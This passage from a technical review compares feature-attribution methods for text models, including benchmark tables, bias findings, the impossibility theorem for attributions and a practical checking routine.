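| Leave-one-out, zero vector | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Gradient methods came first or second on all three tasks, and did so again with an LSTM and a convolutional network. LIME came first in two of the nine cases. The versions of gradient times input differ only in how they combine the products from each embedding dimension. Averaging the products did badly, and it ranks tokens in the same order as the usual formula, which sums them. Taking the norm of the vector of products worked well but loses the sign. The usual formula also failed on BERT in the tests with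 planted shortcuts.

The average is hard to interpret because it includes agreement with people, which isn't the same as faithfulness. On film reviews, random scores had a better average than both leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values, so small differences in the average mean little. The separate results are more informative. Leave-one-out, sampled Shapley values and LIME best predicted the model's confidence, which Atanasova and colleagues expected because those methods compute their scores from changes in confidence. But gradient methods did best on the masking test, even though leave-one-out also masks words. Leave-one-out masks one word at a time, while the test masks at least a tenth of the text, so the advantage of computing scores by masking words doesn't always carry over to larger deletions.

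Instead of ranking the methods, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured how often they agree. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. They compared DistilBERT with a two-directional LSTM, training each three times and explaining 500 texts per trained model:

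| Methods compared | DistilBERT, reviews | DistilBERT, sentence pairs | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

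The reviews are single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the sentence pairs come from MNLI. Gradient SHAP is a version of SHAP based on integrated gradients. For DistilBERT on the reviews, Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP ranked only about 52% of token pairs in the same order, although both are supposed to approximate SHAP values. For the LSTM, they agreed on about 90%. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also agree far less on the transformer, so their close agreement on older networks doesn't show that they are interchangeable.

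A low $\tau$ can exaggerate the disagreement between methods because every token counts equally. Suppose a text has 3 important tokens and 20 that hardly matter. If two methods rank the same three at the top in the same order but put the other 20 in unrelated orders, $\tau$ will be only about 0.25. In a real example from Neely and colleagues, the heat maps for "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial" highlight roughly the same words, but the average $\tau$ is 0.01. Comparing the top few words is more useful for most purposes, though the right number varies with the text.

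Neely and colleagues rightly conclude that researchers should stop judging attention weights by their agreement with other attributions, since those attributions don't agree with one another. They also suggest having people check whether an explanation matches their intuition. This is less helpful for finding errors in a model, because if a model relies on the surname "Kolstad", its explanation should look wrong.

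### Newer tests

EvalxNLP, the toolkit from Dhaini and colleagues, randomly removes some of the numbers in a word's embedding instead of deleting the whole word. The amount removed depends on the word's score. Dhaini and colleagues cite evidence that this measures faithfulness more accurately, but it gives the model vectors that match no word.

One study compared eight methods on film reviews, using a version of RoBERTa trained on many languages. DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, especially with the soft scores. Integrated gradients had the best scores for simplicity, and SHAP agreed best with phrases that people had marked. The study used Partition SHAP, which groups neighbouring words, so it may have had an advantage at matching whole phrases. The simplicity scores reward attributions that concentrate on a few words. If ten sentences contain the same evidence, an accurate attribution should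 spread the credit across them, which would lower its score. Because the study used only one dataset and one model, its results are a reason to include DeepLIFT when comparing methods on a transformer, but not to choose DeepLIFT without making that comparison.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested attribution methods on texts of 20 random tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, ten times each on these texts. Since neither a token's position nor its identity is related to the label, the top-scoring token should be equally likely to appear anywhere. They measured the difference from that ideal on a scale from 0 to 1.

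Plain gradients had the strongest position bias, or preference for certain positions, in most cases. On texts of full stops and commas, their position bias was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.23 and 0.07 for LIME. ModernBERT generally had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens. With 20 different punctuation marks or symbols in each text, its average position bias was 0.06, compared with 0.30 for BERT, while its average token bias was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for BERT.

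Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal any of this, because both were close to zero for every method. The models had learned nothing useful, so their outputs hardly changed whatever the researchers removed. Users therefore can't detect a biased method from deletion scores when the model has no clear evidence.

Kamp and colleagues also built texts from three real sentences about causes and effects, arranged in every possible order. The models were more than 98% accurate on this task. Attributions for BERT were slightly biased towards the last sentence. For ModernBERT's predictions that a text described a cause, the bias was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME.

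It is hard to tell how much of the bias comes from the attribution methods. Even a model trained on random labels can react more strongly to the first token, and a larger gradient there is then correct. The bias varied between methods on the same model, so the model can't explain all of it, but the methods also measure different things. The method that differed most from the others was the most position-biased in all six combinations of random data and model. This is partly to be expected, because when most methods are nearly unbiased, the most biased one will usually differ most from the rest. An unusual attribution is therefore worth checking again, but being unusual isn't enough reason to reject it.

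Plain gradients can find a planted shortcut token that completely determines BERT's answer, but these results suggest that when the evidence is weak, a word may rank highest because of its position.

### Can attributions help predict a model's answers?

An explanation should help someone predict what a model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions, each about one passage. A language model answered the first question, and a SHAP-based method found the sentence and word in the passage that contributed most to the answer. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then had to predict the first model's answer to the other question, with or without this information. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

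| Information given to GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single-word explanations did not help here. In one example, the explanation for an answer about an engine patent was only that "Arthur" was the most important token, which is almost no help in predicting how the model would answer a different question. Sentences helped much more, but partly because the prompts did not include the passage, so a sentence from it also gave GPT-5-mini facts it could use to answer the second question itself. For Llama, randomly chosen sentences improved predictions by 4.5 points. Using the top sentence instead added about 12 more points, though some of that gain may come from top sentences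 containing more useful facts than random ones.

The gain also depended on the predictor and the wording. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor, Llama's top sentence added only 3.9 points. Adding the top word to the sentence reduced the gain for all three models, even though the explanation then contained more information. Hong and Roth also trained smaller models to imitate the original ones, and attributions did not reliably help there. Their results support giving readers whole sentences but are weak evidence that the attributions revealed how the models worked.

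### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even a complete attribution can give no information about how a model's output responds to small changes to the input.

Two models that each take a single input show why. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. Model A computes $x/2$. Model B computes $x$ when $x$ is at most 1.5 and $3 - x$ when $x$ is larger.

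| | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.1 | Attribution at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

With one input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the total change from the baseline, which is 1 for both models. But a small increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's. Changing A's behaviour near 0 would also change its attribution, even if its behaviour near 2 stayed the same. The attribution depends on a distant baseline, so it doesn't measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

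The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, for any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. DeepLIFT would also fail on models A and B, since completeness alone determines the scores on those models. LIME, leave-one-out and the gradient norm are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't make them reliable.

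It also assumes that the input can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The possible models must be varied enough to combine any nearby behaviour with simple straight-line pieces further away, as neural networks can.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two kinds of nearby behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Call the chance of recognising the first kind the specificity and the chance of recognising the second the sensitivity, each measured for the least favourable model. Then

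$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Random guessing already achieves 1. The proof shows that for any attribution score and any nearby behaviour, some model has both, so there are always two models with the same score and opposite behaviour.

This is a worst-case result that might not hold for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, though none on text. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

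The theorem doesn't directly cover a word that can only be present or absent, because it has just two possible values. But a similar gap exists for such inputs. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, each symptom has a SHAP value of +1, but removing either one raises the score by 3. A position that could hold any word in the vocabulary has many possible values, so questions such as "Would a stronger adjective raise the rating?" come closer to the theorem's conditions.

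Several things remain possible. A SHAP value still correctly reports a word's average effect relative to its baseline. Gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes, and any of these methods works if the model is linear. Most importantly, a user can run the model on the changes in question. Suppose a feature can move by up to $\delta$ in either direction, the model's slope is never steeper than $L$, and the user wants to detect a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials never give a false alarm and detect such a change with a probability of at least

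$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 44 trials are enough for 99%. The number grows quickly when many features change together, and the ten-pixel example needs about 20,000 runs. For text, testing one specific edit takes only one extra run.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and argues that failure on simple functions is more surprising. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail, which is another reason to score whole phrases or sentences when their words interact.

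### A checking routine

A user can run a small test on a model before relying on its attributions, because no published ranking can show which method suits that particular model.

1. Plant a shortcut. For a classifier that the user can retrain, add texts with an invented token pair and repeat the two accuracy checks from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* A pair is a better test than a single token. On the LSTM, every method in the table did worse on the two-token shortcuts than on the single token, and the gradient norm found only about half of the tokens in each pair. The planted texts should be as long as the real ones. If retraining isn't possible, put an invented fact in a language model's prompt and ask about it, after checking that the model can't answer without it. Then state the fact twice. A method that gives both copies almost no credit will also miss redundant evidence in real prompts.

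2. If the method draws random samples, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do, repeat the attribution with different seeds and compare the top few words. Someone who wants to make a claim about a training method, and not just one finished model, should also retrain the model with several seeds, because another copy may use different words.

3. Compare two methods that work differently, such as LIME and integrated gradients, with the same target score and units. DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP are too similar for their agreement to mean much. Words near the top of both lists are good candidates for the next step. A word near the top of only one needs more investigation, perhaps because it is redundant or because one method has a bad baseline.

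4. Turn the attribution into a claim about behaviour and change the text to test it. If the scores suggest that a classifier relies on a director's name, replace the name in a few dozen reviews and count how often the label changes. Make a similar replacement for a low-scoring name, such as a minor actor's, to see how much any change of name matters. If two words may be redundant, remove each alone and then both together. If order may matter, swap them. When the output doesn't change as the claim predicts, the claim is wrong for those texts, however stable the scores were and however many methods agreed.
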